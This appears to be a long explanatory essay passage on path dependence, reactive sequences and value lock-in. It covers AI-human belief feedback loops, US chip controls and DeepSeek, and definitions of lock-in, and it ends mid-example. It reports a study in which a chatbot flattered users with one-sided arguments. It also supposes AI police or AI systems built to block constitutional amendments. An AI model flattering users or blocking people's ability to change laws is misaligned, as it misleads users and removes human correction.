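Governments can sometimes break a pattern that a market could not. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. Pierson gives the similar example of Britain's move to metric units, but considers it modest because the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at the same time. A government is much less likely to force a change that would badly hurt a powerful group. The great powers have no authority above them that could break a pattern among them in this way.

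Critics think this account makes politics look too stable. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen has shown that institutions often survive by changing what they do. Germany's apprenticeship system goes back to an 1897 law meant to strengthen conservative craftsmen against the labour movement, but unions later became some of its strongest supporters. Similarly, a government might keep an AI-enforced constitution for centuries while officials gradually changed what its terms meant. Scott Page, who studies path dependence mathematically, adds that increasing returns are not enough to cause path dependence. One option's growth must also hurt the others, as when people who have learned one keyboard layout have less reason to learn a second. Two AI companies could therefore both enjoy increasing returns without either driving out the other.

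### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Feedback might also affect what people believe. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text that people write. People then read what the models produce, and some of what these readers write next is used to train later models. If this loop strengthens whatever opinions were initially common, a society could end up with a narrow set of beliefs that nobody chose.

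Part of the loop clearly exists. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled more than five million web pages and estimated that about 24 per cent of the pages open to web crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was only about 12 per cent on the best-connected sites, so a developer who favours those sites when choosing training data would take in less AI text.

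*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the feedback loop between an AI system and its users could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. In its mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. Users give the AI their current estimates and how confident they are in them. The AI combines these and reports the result, which users merge with their own measurements.

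Two weights describe how much each side relies on the other. The AI multiplies each user's confidence by λ₁, and users multiply the AI's confidence by λ₂. A weight of 1 counts the stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and then count that evidence again.

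On each round trip from the users to the AI and back, this recycled confidence is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled opinions and everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, and the group has zero probability of settling on the true value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the group learns the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and errors in the first few measurements have a lasting effect, as the first few draws from the urn do.

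Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member of a large group less weight, so even a billion users may not push the product above 1. Suppose the AI gives all its users together the weight of one person, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1). The product is then λ₂, and the loop runs away only if users treat the AI as more confident than it is. The result also doesn't show how large the error would be. An estimate that stays slightly wrong forever counts as false, and with many users even the first round pools a lot of independent evidence, so the error could be small. Facts from outside the loop, such as experiments and fact-checking, could also pull beliefs back towards the truth.

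The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence about people, because all the agents were copies of one model, the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence entered the simulation.

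The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean roughly that a typical pair fell within the same cluster of 1,000. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

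Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The stronger result came from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. At all three switches that the team could study, the trend in diversity turned downwards on the main measure. To check whether the change came from different people using the site, the team also followed the most active 1 per cent of users. All six versions of that analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

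The study did not measure anyone's beliefs. People who ask about fewer moral topics may not have changed their minds about any of them, and a newer model might attract different questions because it is better at answering them. A year of data also could not show that a loss of diversity was permanent. Qiu and colleagues' model of the feedback loop shows how it could lock in a false belief, but the data do not show that this has happened. They call the evidence early-stage and say that they do not know why the drops occurred.

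### Does AI make people's views more alike?

Studies from 2026 give fairly good evidence that AI makes writing more alike, and much weaker evidence that it does the same to opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than in the group without AI. People who used it only for information or advice wrote much like those without it. However, the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may already have cared less about the question. A second test avoided this problem by having models from three companies revise essays that students had written in 2021. All three moved the essays in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions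 had gone in many different directions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,290 writing sessions, also found that people covered a narrower range of topics when they wrote with an AI assistant.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to online contests since 2019. The code had become more alike on the surface, but the study found no sign that the programmers' approaches had. More of them now set the starting number for their random processes to 42, an old coding joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Language models seem to have spread this habit. It is a small and almost certainly harmless example of an arbitrary early convention growing through feedback.

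The most direct test of political opinion found no convergence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The policy conversations shifted people's opinions by an average of about one point on a ten-point scale. Opinions ended up about 0.1 points more spread out than before, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. However, the six models, each from a different company, had very similar effects on people's views, so competition between companies may offer less protection against a shared bias than one might hope.

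Talking to a chatbot made people's choices more alike in an experiment with about 1,500 participants, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and gave 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had expected the chatbot to push participants further apart.

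This kind of convergence is not necessarily bad. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were more accurate, so some of them moved closer together because they had learned the same facts. In the model from Qiu and colleagues, the danger is agreement that grows from recycled opinions. Questions with known answers help researchers distinguish this from learning, which they cannot do by measuring only how similar people's answers are.

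AI can also make a discussion more varied. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), the average similarity between people's own posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 when AI agents joined in. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that large effects in either direction are unlikely. It predicts that most people will keep reading little political news, and that AI will reinforce their existing habits more than it changes their opinions.

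None of these studies tests the whole loop. They measure how a model affects people, mostly over a single conversation or piece of writing, but not how those people then affect the next model. The loop reinforces itself only if the two effects are strong enough together, and an experiment on one of them cannot establish that. A fuller test would randomly assign large groups to different chatbots for months, train new models on what each group wrote, and see whether the groups grew more different from one another while each became more uniform. AI companies could run such a test, but outsiders would find it much harder. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could study part of the loop with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

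People may also respond to the loop itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two prominent scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow or reverse it. The same objection applies here. If people noticed that chatbots were pushing everyone towards the same opinions, many would trust them less. In the mathematical model this would lower λ₂, and enough distrust would bring the product back below 1.

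## Reactive sequences: how one event provokes the next

Positive feedback keeps a society on the path it has already taken. An early event can also have lasting effects by provoking a response, which provokes another, until the result looks nothing like the event that started it. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, counts both processes as path dependence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an early pattern reproduces itself. *Path dependency and contingency*, a commentary on the article, gives the example of American transport, where the Interstate highway programme of the 1950s favoured cars over trains and it is now hard to run a passenger railway profitably. In a reactive sequence, each event responds to the one before and may reverse it.

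Guatemala went through a reactive sequence that lasted a century. In the 1870s President Justo Rufino Barrios began turning communal land into private estates. In 1944 an uprising ended a long dictatorship, and in 1952 an elected government started giving land to peasants. Landowners, army officers and the United States wanted to remove that government, and a coup did so in 1954. Military regimes then dominated the country until 1986.

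Mahoney sets three conditions for path dependence of either kind. The outcome must be highly sensitive to events early in the sequence, those events must be contingent, and the process must then have inertia, so that once it is heading for an outcome it tends to keep going. In a self-reinforcing sequence, inertia means that the same arrangement persists. In a reactive sequence, a small event can start a series of changes to the arrangement, each of which makes the next one likely.

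### What holds a chain together

In a later article on Central America, *Los patrones de dependencia en los cambios de régimen*, Mahoney borrows the sociologist Andrew Abbott's phrase "inherent logic of events". One event leads to the next through a predictable pattern of reaction and counter-reaction. Often the people who lose from an institution resist it, and those who benefit from it retaliate. Both kinds of sequence can start from the same institution, because its beneficiaries keep it in place while its victims organise against it. Even if the resistance fails to change the institution, it can start a conflict that ends in something new, such as a different kind of regime.

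Mahoney compares five countries whose liberal governments all promoted private land and export crops, mostly between 1870 and 1930. Guatemala and El Salvador chose radical versions of the policy, with more coercion and larger estates than in Costa Rica, and ended up under harsh military rule. Costa Rica chose a milder version and has been a democracy since 1953. Nicaragua's policy was about as radical as Guatemala's, but foreign intervention cut the reforms short, and the country ended up with a traditional dictatorship. Its case shows that outside interference can break a predictable chain of reactions.

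The contingent event that starts a chain is its breakpoint. Later causes may matter just as much, but earlier events made them likely. Guatemala's 1952 land reform helped cause the coup, for example, but some attempt at redistribution was likely once the dictatorship had fallen in a country with so many landless peasants. Barrios had more room to choose, as Costa Rica's milder policy suggests. Historians could trace any chain of causes back forever, so Mahoney begins at the breakpoint, the choice that sharply narrowed the range of possible outcomes.

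### From flooded mines to railways

Mahoney's main example of a reactive sequence is the historian Jack Goldstone's account of how England industrialised. England had little forest and plenty of coal, so people burned coal for heat. Miners used up the coal near the surface and dug deeper, where water flooded the mines. Mine owners needed better pumps, and the steam engine provided them. Better engines made coal cheaper, which made iron cheaper, and iron and steam made railways and steamships possible. These carried factory goods to a mass market.

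How likely was each step, given the one before? The figures below are rough guesses for the sake of illustration.

| Event | Next step | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Coal near the surface runs out | Miners dig deeper and the mines flood | 95% |
| The mines flood | Someone builds a steam engine to pump them | 50% |
| Steam engines pump mines | Engineers improve the engines and coal gets cheaper | 90% |
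| Coal gets cheaper | Iron gets cheaper | 80% |
| Iron is cheap and engines are good | Railways and steamships carry goods to a mass market | 90% |

The steam engine is the weakest link, because mine owners had other ways to remove water. They could haul it up in buckets or dig a drainage tunnel into the hillside, according to Lumen Learning's *Iron Making*. Copper and tin mines used horses to drive their pumps. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, explains that coal mines had to pump much more water, because the country needed far more coal. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was expensive and wasted most of its fuel, so it paid mainly where coal was cheap, as it was at a coal mine. But scientists already knew that condensing steam could pull a piston with great force, and Thomas Savery had introduced a different steam pump in 1698. Two such inventions within 14 years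 suggest that the engine was not a fluke, and 50 per cent may be too low.

Cheaper iron also depended on ironmasters learning to smelt ore with coke, which is made from coal, instead of charcoal. Abraham Darby managed this in 1709, before Newcomen's engine existed.

The chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the five figures, about 31 per cent, as in Dunning's example of a country staying on its path. Five steps at 80 per cent each give 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so an outcome can be unlikely at the start even when each step towards it is likely. This makes Mahoney's third condition hard to meet. For a five-step chain to have even an 80 per cent chance of reaching its end, each step needs a chance of almost 96 per cent.

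The product is the chance of reaching railways by this route. The chance of reaching them by any route was higher, because even if horses had gone on pumping the mines, someone might still have built a steam engine later for a cotton mill. Intervening would have mattered more at some steps than at others. Raising the engine's chance from 50 to 60 per cent would have raised the chance of completing the chain from 31 to 37 per cent, while making it certain that the mines flooded would have added less than two points.

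### American export controls and Chinese chips

The contest over AI chips looks like an ongoing reactive sequence. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, China's largest technology company, on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Meanwhile, the Chinese government supported domestic producers, and its grants to Huawei reached 7.3 billion yuan in 2023. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and a projected $12 billion in 2026.

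The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek now runs a model on those chips. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of several of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend processors. At the start of December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The system was already handling large numbers of user requests.

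All these events are documented, but some of the causal links between them are inferred, and the link from American controls to Chinese investment is only partly documented. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and Huawei announced its Ascend 910 processor in 2018, both before the Entity List decision. A third national fund, set up in 2024, was more than twice as large as the first. The controls probably made Chinese leaders more willing to pay for it, but those leaders already wanted a domestic industry. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that attributes a larger role to the controls.

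The link from investment to usable chips is better documented, since DeepSeek is serving real users with them. Chinese chips do well at inference (running a finished model), but Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that they struggled with training, the harder work of creating a model. The advance in the headline was in refining a model, a late stage of training.

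DeepSeek's reasons for turning to Huawei are mostly inferred. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which DeepSeek has good models but cannot buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove their worth. On this account, the controls would be a direct cause. Shan and Patel also mention pressure within China to use domestic technology. A person close to DeepSeek confirmed to 凤凰网 that working with domestic chipmakers was a priority this year (*DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, 2026), but this does not establish why. Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

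Easing the controls might not undo the reaction. Chinese firms were still hurrying to replace Western technology in December 2025, when President Trump seemed ready to loosen the controls (Ruwitch, 2025, *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip*). A supplier that has cut off its customers once could do it again. And once engineers have written software for Ascend chips, others have a reason to use the chips too, because of increasing returns.

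On 16 November 2026, Washington issued a rule against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Two weeks later a White House adviser threatened tighter controls if banned chips turned out to have reached China, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. Shares in Chinese chip suppliers rose sharply, which Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* attributes to investors' hopes that AI developers will buy more domestic chips. Washington's next move is uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly.

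It is too early to call the controls a failure. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to chips could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. The controls could slow Chinese AI for years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Whether they backfired would then depend on which effect lasted longer and mattered more.

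### Can any history become a chain?

With enough intermediate steps, a historian can claim that almost any event led to almost any later one. A history of the chip industry could start with the invention of the transistor or with the Chinese Civil War. Page makes a related complaint in *Path Dependence*, that people now apply the term to almost any process in which they can find or claim increasing returns.

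The best reply is to require anyone who proposes a chain to name what else could have happened at each link and explain why the next event would then have been less likely. Kaufman (2017), in *Great Transformations but no Critical Junctures?*, recommends the political scientist Jack Levy's rule that counterfactuals should rewrite as little history as possible. For example, historians can reason about how the European powers would have behaved over the following weeks if the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 had failed. This is much harder when many people are making decisions in different places.

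García-Montoya and Mahoney judge how necessary a cause was by the size of the smallest change to history that would produce the same outcome without it. By this measure, Newcomen's engine was far from necessary for deep coal mines if a few more horses would have been enough, and much closer to necessary if the mines would have required some quite different invention.

DeepSeek's turn to Huawei passes this test fairly well. The rewrite is small, because it only requires letting one company buy as many American chips as it wanted. DeepSeek would probably have bought them, since it trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips in 2024. The link from controls to Chinese investment does worse, because removing the controls would change the plans of several governments and dozens of companies, and China was already investing.

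It is also doubtful that the Entity List decision was a breakpoint. American officials had worried about Huawei for years, and a different administration might well have restricted it a little later. If so, the decision was an ordinary step in a longer rivalry, and reversing it would have changed the timing more than the outcome.

### Lasting effects in the wrong direction

Reactive sequences make it harder to meet the third condition for leverage, that people can foresee the direction of their influence. In the late twentieth century many Latin American governments adopted market reforms. In some countries the established parties all came to support them, which left opponents with no major party to vote for. The political scientist Kenneth Roberts describes how opponents turned to street protests and then to elections, where they destroyed the main parties and brought new left-wing populist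 ones to power. Venezuela's government announced its reforms in 1989, and deadly riots followed within weeks. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who went on to nationalise large parts of the economy. The reforms changed Venezuelan politics for decades, but in nearly the opposite direction from what the reformers wanted.

*Changing Course in Latin America* (Roberts, 2015) argues that a reaction can lock in the change that provoked it, instead of reversing it, if the new institutions give opponents a way to press their demands from within. A reformer therefore needs to know who will lose from a policy and how they will be able to respond.

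Such forecasts quickly become unreliable as the chain gets longer. Suppose an adviser predicts each reaction correctly 80 per cent of the time, and every mistake reverses the direction of the final effect. Two mistakes cancel out, so the adviser is right about the direction whenever the number of mistakes is even. The chance of being right is 80 per cent after one reaction, 61 per cent after three, and 54 per cent after five, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. After five reactions, the expected benefit of acting on the advice is about 8 per cent of what it would be if the adviser were certain to be right, however long the effect lasts.

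Real mistakes rarely reverse an effect completely, so this exaggerates the problem. It is still a reason to prefer actions whose good effects do not depend on a long series of responses by rivals. For instance, a government trying to secure a lead in AI has to consider that a rival might go to war to prevent it.

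## Lock-in: what the word means and whether it is always bad

Forecasts fail over long chains of reactions, so anyone trying to influence the long run has reason to look for outcomes that would last without further help. Philosophers call this lock-in, but some mean that nobody can change the outcome any more, while others mean only that it is very unlikely to change. A society can meet one definition without the other.

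### Four definitions

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rules the globe and humanity may never get free. *Value lock-in*, a page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible), similarly defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

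Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the future becomes locked in when notable uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance. The paper avoids Ord's definition because it depends on who has which options, which is often hard to say. For example, AI police officers built to dislike any change in the law could let a change through but would never want to, and it is unclear whether that makes change impossible.

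The probabilities in this definition are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. They are not anyone's actual opinions, so learning something does not by itself count as lock-in. Counting the votes after an election removes a lot of uncertainty, but the voters had already settled the result.

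In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) considers a narrower case, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If AGI makes such an agency possible and the agency's values are stable, those values are locked in.

Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about global value lock-in, where powerful actors who might have ended up with many different values all hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This has to last at least millions of years, but it need not last forever, since an alien civilisation might end it after a billion. It does not require a single ruler either, so two rival blocs that each kept their own creed would qualify.

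In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. In the first, which is the only one that fits Riedel's definition of lock-in, an immortal power could take over the world and forbid deviation. In the second, competition could continue until the values that spread best had displaced the rest.

In the Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill considers the definition of lock-in based on uncertainty the best available, but still finds the term awkward. No clear line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". The definition of persistent path dependence, unlike the others, also requires that the effect was avoidable and that it changes the expected value of the future.

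### A constitution with an 85 per cent chance

Suppose a world government will eventually settle on one of four constitutions, A, B, C or D, each with a 25 per cent chance. A founding conference then raises A's chance to 85 per cent and lowers the others to 5 per cent each.

Before the conference, the best possible guess about the final constitution had a 75 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 15 per cent afterwards. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possibilities. It falls from 2 bits to about 0.85, as if the number of equally likely constitutions had dropped from 4 to 1.8. This is a large reduction, but all four constitutions are still possible if 5 per cent counts as a non-trivial chance, so this is a borderline case of lock-in on the definition based on uncertainty. If the conference had left the three less likely constitutions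 with a 0.1 per cent chance each, there would be little doubt that it had caused lock-in.

We cannot tell from the figures alone whether the case meets Ord's definition. Parliament may be able to replace A by a simple majority, and A may be likely to last only because nearly everyone likes it. Change is then easy, and nothing is locked in. But the figures could be the same if AI systems block every amendment and the remaining 15 per cent is the chance that they break down. To apply Riedel's definition, we would need to know whether the world government is one agency with stable values or a coalition whose members keep changing their minds.

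Assessing persistent path dependence also requires knowing how good the constitutions are. Suppose A is worth 100, B 60, C 40 and D nothing. Before the conference, the expected value is 50. It rises to 90 when A becomes 85 per cent likely, but would have fallen to 10 if D had become that likely instead. Uncertainty falls by the same amount in both cases. If all four constitutions were equally good, the conference could lock one in without making the future any better or worse.

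### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly about unusual cases. In the table, a hegemon is a state that dominates all the others.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Much less uncertainty | One ruler with stable values | Persistent path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who could change course but never will | Not for the rulers | Yes | Yes, if they act as one | Yes, if others could have ruled |
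| A permanent cycle of boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can end it | Yes for the cycle, no for a given year | No | Yes, if it was avoidable and matters |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it was avoidable |
| A hegemon whose regime keeps changing | Not for the regime | Perhaps only about who dominates | No | Yes, if it matters who dominates |
| A society open to argument that has finished reflecting | No | Yes | Only if it has a single ruling agency | Only if it could have ended up elsewhere |

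The first case is the main reason to doubt Ord's wording. Prisoners are no better off under a dictator who could free them tomorrow, but certainly won't, than under one who can't. MacAskill counts such rulers among the central examples that people want the word "lock-in" to cover. One could revise Ord's definition to consider only what people other than the ruler can change, but then it would also cover any country whose citizens could not remove a president before the next election.

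Defining lock-in as a state of society that persists is a problem when an economy is stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. The economy keeps changing, yet its range of possible futures has become narrow. We can solve this by specifying that the cycle is locked in, not the unemployment rate in a particular year.

Whether extinction counts as lock-in also depends on which feature of the future we consider. Extinction settles whether there will be humans, but perhaps not whether there will be a civilisation in this part of the universe. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50 per cent. On those guesses, the chance that the region would stay empty is at most about a quarter. Extinction also fits poorly under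 global value lock-in, since it leaves no powerful actors to hold values.

MacAskill's example of a changing hegemon is a world dominated by either the United States or China after the arrival of superintelligence, though either country's government might change dramatically over the centuries. Suppose that American dominance raised the chance of constitution A only from 25 to 40 per cent, and left the others with 20 per cent each. Entropy would fall only from 2 bits to 1.92, so nobody would say that a constitution was locked in. But the expected value would rise from 50 to 60, and if that difference lasted, it would matter enormously. Cases like this are the best argument for MacAskill's concept over the others.

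Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the definition based on uncertainty does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument. Ord's definition does better here, because people in that society could change their minds. If every society that reflected long enough would reach the same conclusions, those conclusions would not show persistent path dependence, although whether a society ever got to reflect might still depend on the path.

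It can also be hard to say when lock-in happens. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95 per cent chance of success, ten stages cover more than 10,000 years, and the government has about a 60 per cent chance of completing them all. If it faced the same 5 per cent risk every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. Much of the uncertainty could therefore disappear before anyone had the means to hold power for even a century. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that holding power for thousands of years is no riskier than holding it for the first decade.

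### The case against permanence

The usual argument against lock-in has two stated premises. Present values contain serious errors, and fixing those values would stop anyone from correcting them.

History supports the first premise. MacAskill's favourite example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics seriously, but still thought slavery justified because some people could not live well without it. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to make no such mistake. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post, adds that people are poor judges of their own competence in philosophy, so feeling certain is weak evidence of being right. Someone who denies that there are moral truths can still accept the premise by treating values as mistaken if people would give them up after learning more and thinking for longer.

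The second premise is nearly true by definition if people lock in the content of their values. It would not apply to an arrangement that could correct itself.

The argument also needs a third premise that its supporters seldom state, which is that later generations would correct more mistakes than they made. Suppose people are 80 per cent sure that a rule is right. If they make it permanent, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping the right rule. If they leave it open, assume that later generations have a 90 per cent chance of correcting it if it is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of dropping it if it is right. The chance of ending up with the right rule is then

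0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90 per cent.

Leaving the rule open is better. But if the chance of dropping a good rule were above 22.5 per cent, making it permanent would be better. At 30 per cent, for example, the total for leaving the rule open would be only 74 per cent.

For a rule that people are 99 per cent sure about, such as the ban on slavery, the break-even point is just under 1 per cent, so even a small risk that later generations will bring slavery back is a reason to make the ban permanent. Overconfidence weakens this conclusion. If rules that feel 99 per cent certain are right only 90 per cent of the time, the break-even point rises to 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which they may not be. Still, it seems sensible to make very few rules permanent, and only those that pass this test even when we judge our own reliability harshly.

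Hanson gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He thinks expert deliberation has not been a large force in changing values so far, and he sees little reason to expect that to change. MacAskill hopes that reason, empathy and persuasion will improve moral views, but agrees that they will not win automatically. He expects that, without any restrictions, the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals will suppress the others. In that case, leaving values open might let whoever wins determine them.

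### What might have to last

Some good things are worth much less if they are temporary. A basic right that any later majority can abolish gives no protection from that majority. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation has to work every time, because a single failure could defeat its purpose, even after 900 years of success. Finnveden et al. mention both as things people might reasonably want to make last.

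Some institutions and ideas, including a rule against premature lock-in, have to be permanent in order to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". They have to last because even a small yearly risk accumulates. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the world enters some state it never leaves. The chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. A society that wants to stay open for that long has to actively push the yearly risk close to zero and keep it there, which is already a form of stability.

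A rule against lock-in may also have a nearer benefit. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023) quotes a passage from *What We Owe the Future* in which MacAskill argues that if everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, there would be less pressure to be the first to do so. Countries would have less reason to rush AI development or to attack a rival that seemed to be ahead. This only works if the rule is credible, and one that might lapse in ten years would not reassure a country worried about what rivals could do after that.

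Hanson objects that a body strong enough to stop every country from dominating the world would be well placed to dominate it. He thinks that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under competition, and complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk. The objection is strong against a general ban on lock-in, because the enforcer would have to judge which political movements were becoming too successful, but weaker against a ban on a particular weapon, where inspectors can look for something specific. Even a narrow rule might expand, though. MacAskill notes that a world that at first committed only to minimal moral norms might drift into a much more complete lock-in.

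### Fixing a procedure and leaving the results open

One compromise is to protect how a society makes decisions, but not the decisions themselves. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, MacAskill compares this to the convention that drafted the United States Constitution. It fixed a process, not a particular outcome, and that process allowed experiments.

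The most ambitious version is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then put off irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, until it had worked out what is worth aiming for. Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating the question for 10,000 years. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years would be 0.001 per cent of that time, a short delay for the sake of avoiding a permanent mistake.

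*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay by Felix Stocker, questions whether humanity could reach a long reflection without first making the decisions it was supposed to think about. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, which people would want to consider carefully first. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up their own gains for distant descendants. The first group to break an agreement to wait might claim the galaxy, and if everyone expected someone to break it, waiting would seem pointless. Preventing this would probably take an authoritarian government.

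Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long pause for reflection would itself change people. They would grow used to a static world and might come to admire it. Within decades, many small choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war. If ending the pause required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the related worry that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

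One reply in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that the pause need only rule out changes that are irreversible in principle, not those that are merely very hard to reverse. Another participant answered that reversibility always depends on how much effort and resources people can spend, and that if these were unlimited, perhaps only extinction would be irreversible. That seems right, and it means supporters must choose between a loose pause that might permit most of what it was meant to postpone and a strict one that would need a frighteningly powerful government.

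MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, of which the long reflection would be one possible version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses its title word for an intermediate stage at which a society is heading towards one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground without knowing where they should end up. The essay contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopias have usually looked dreadful to later generations, and protopianism gives little guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safe.

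The philosopher John Rawls described primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill proposes equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, arranging debates so that better arguments win over time, and being stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The list is provisional. Viatopia does not make the long reflection's most extreme demand, that the world stop for 10,000 years.

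### No procedure is neutral

Even a fair procedure favours some results. Suppose that 100 people choose between constitutions A, B and C, and rank them as follows.

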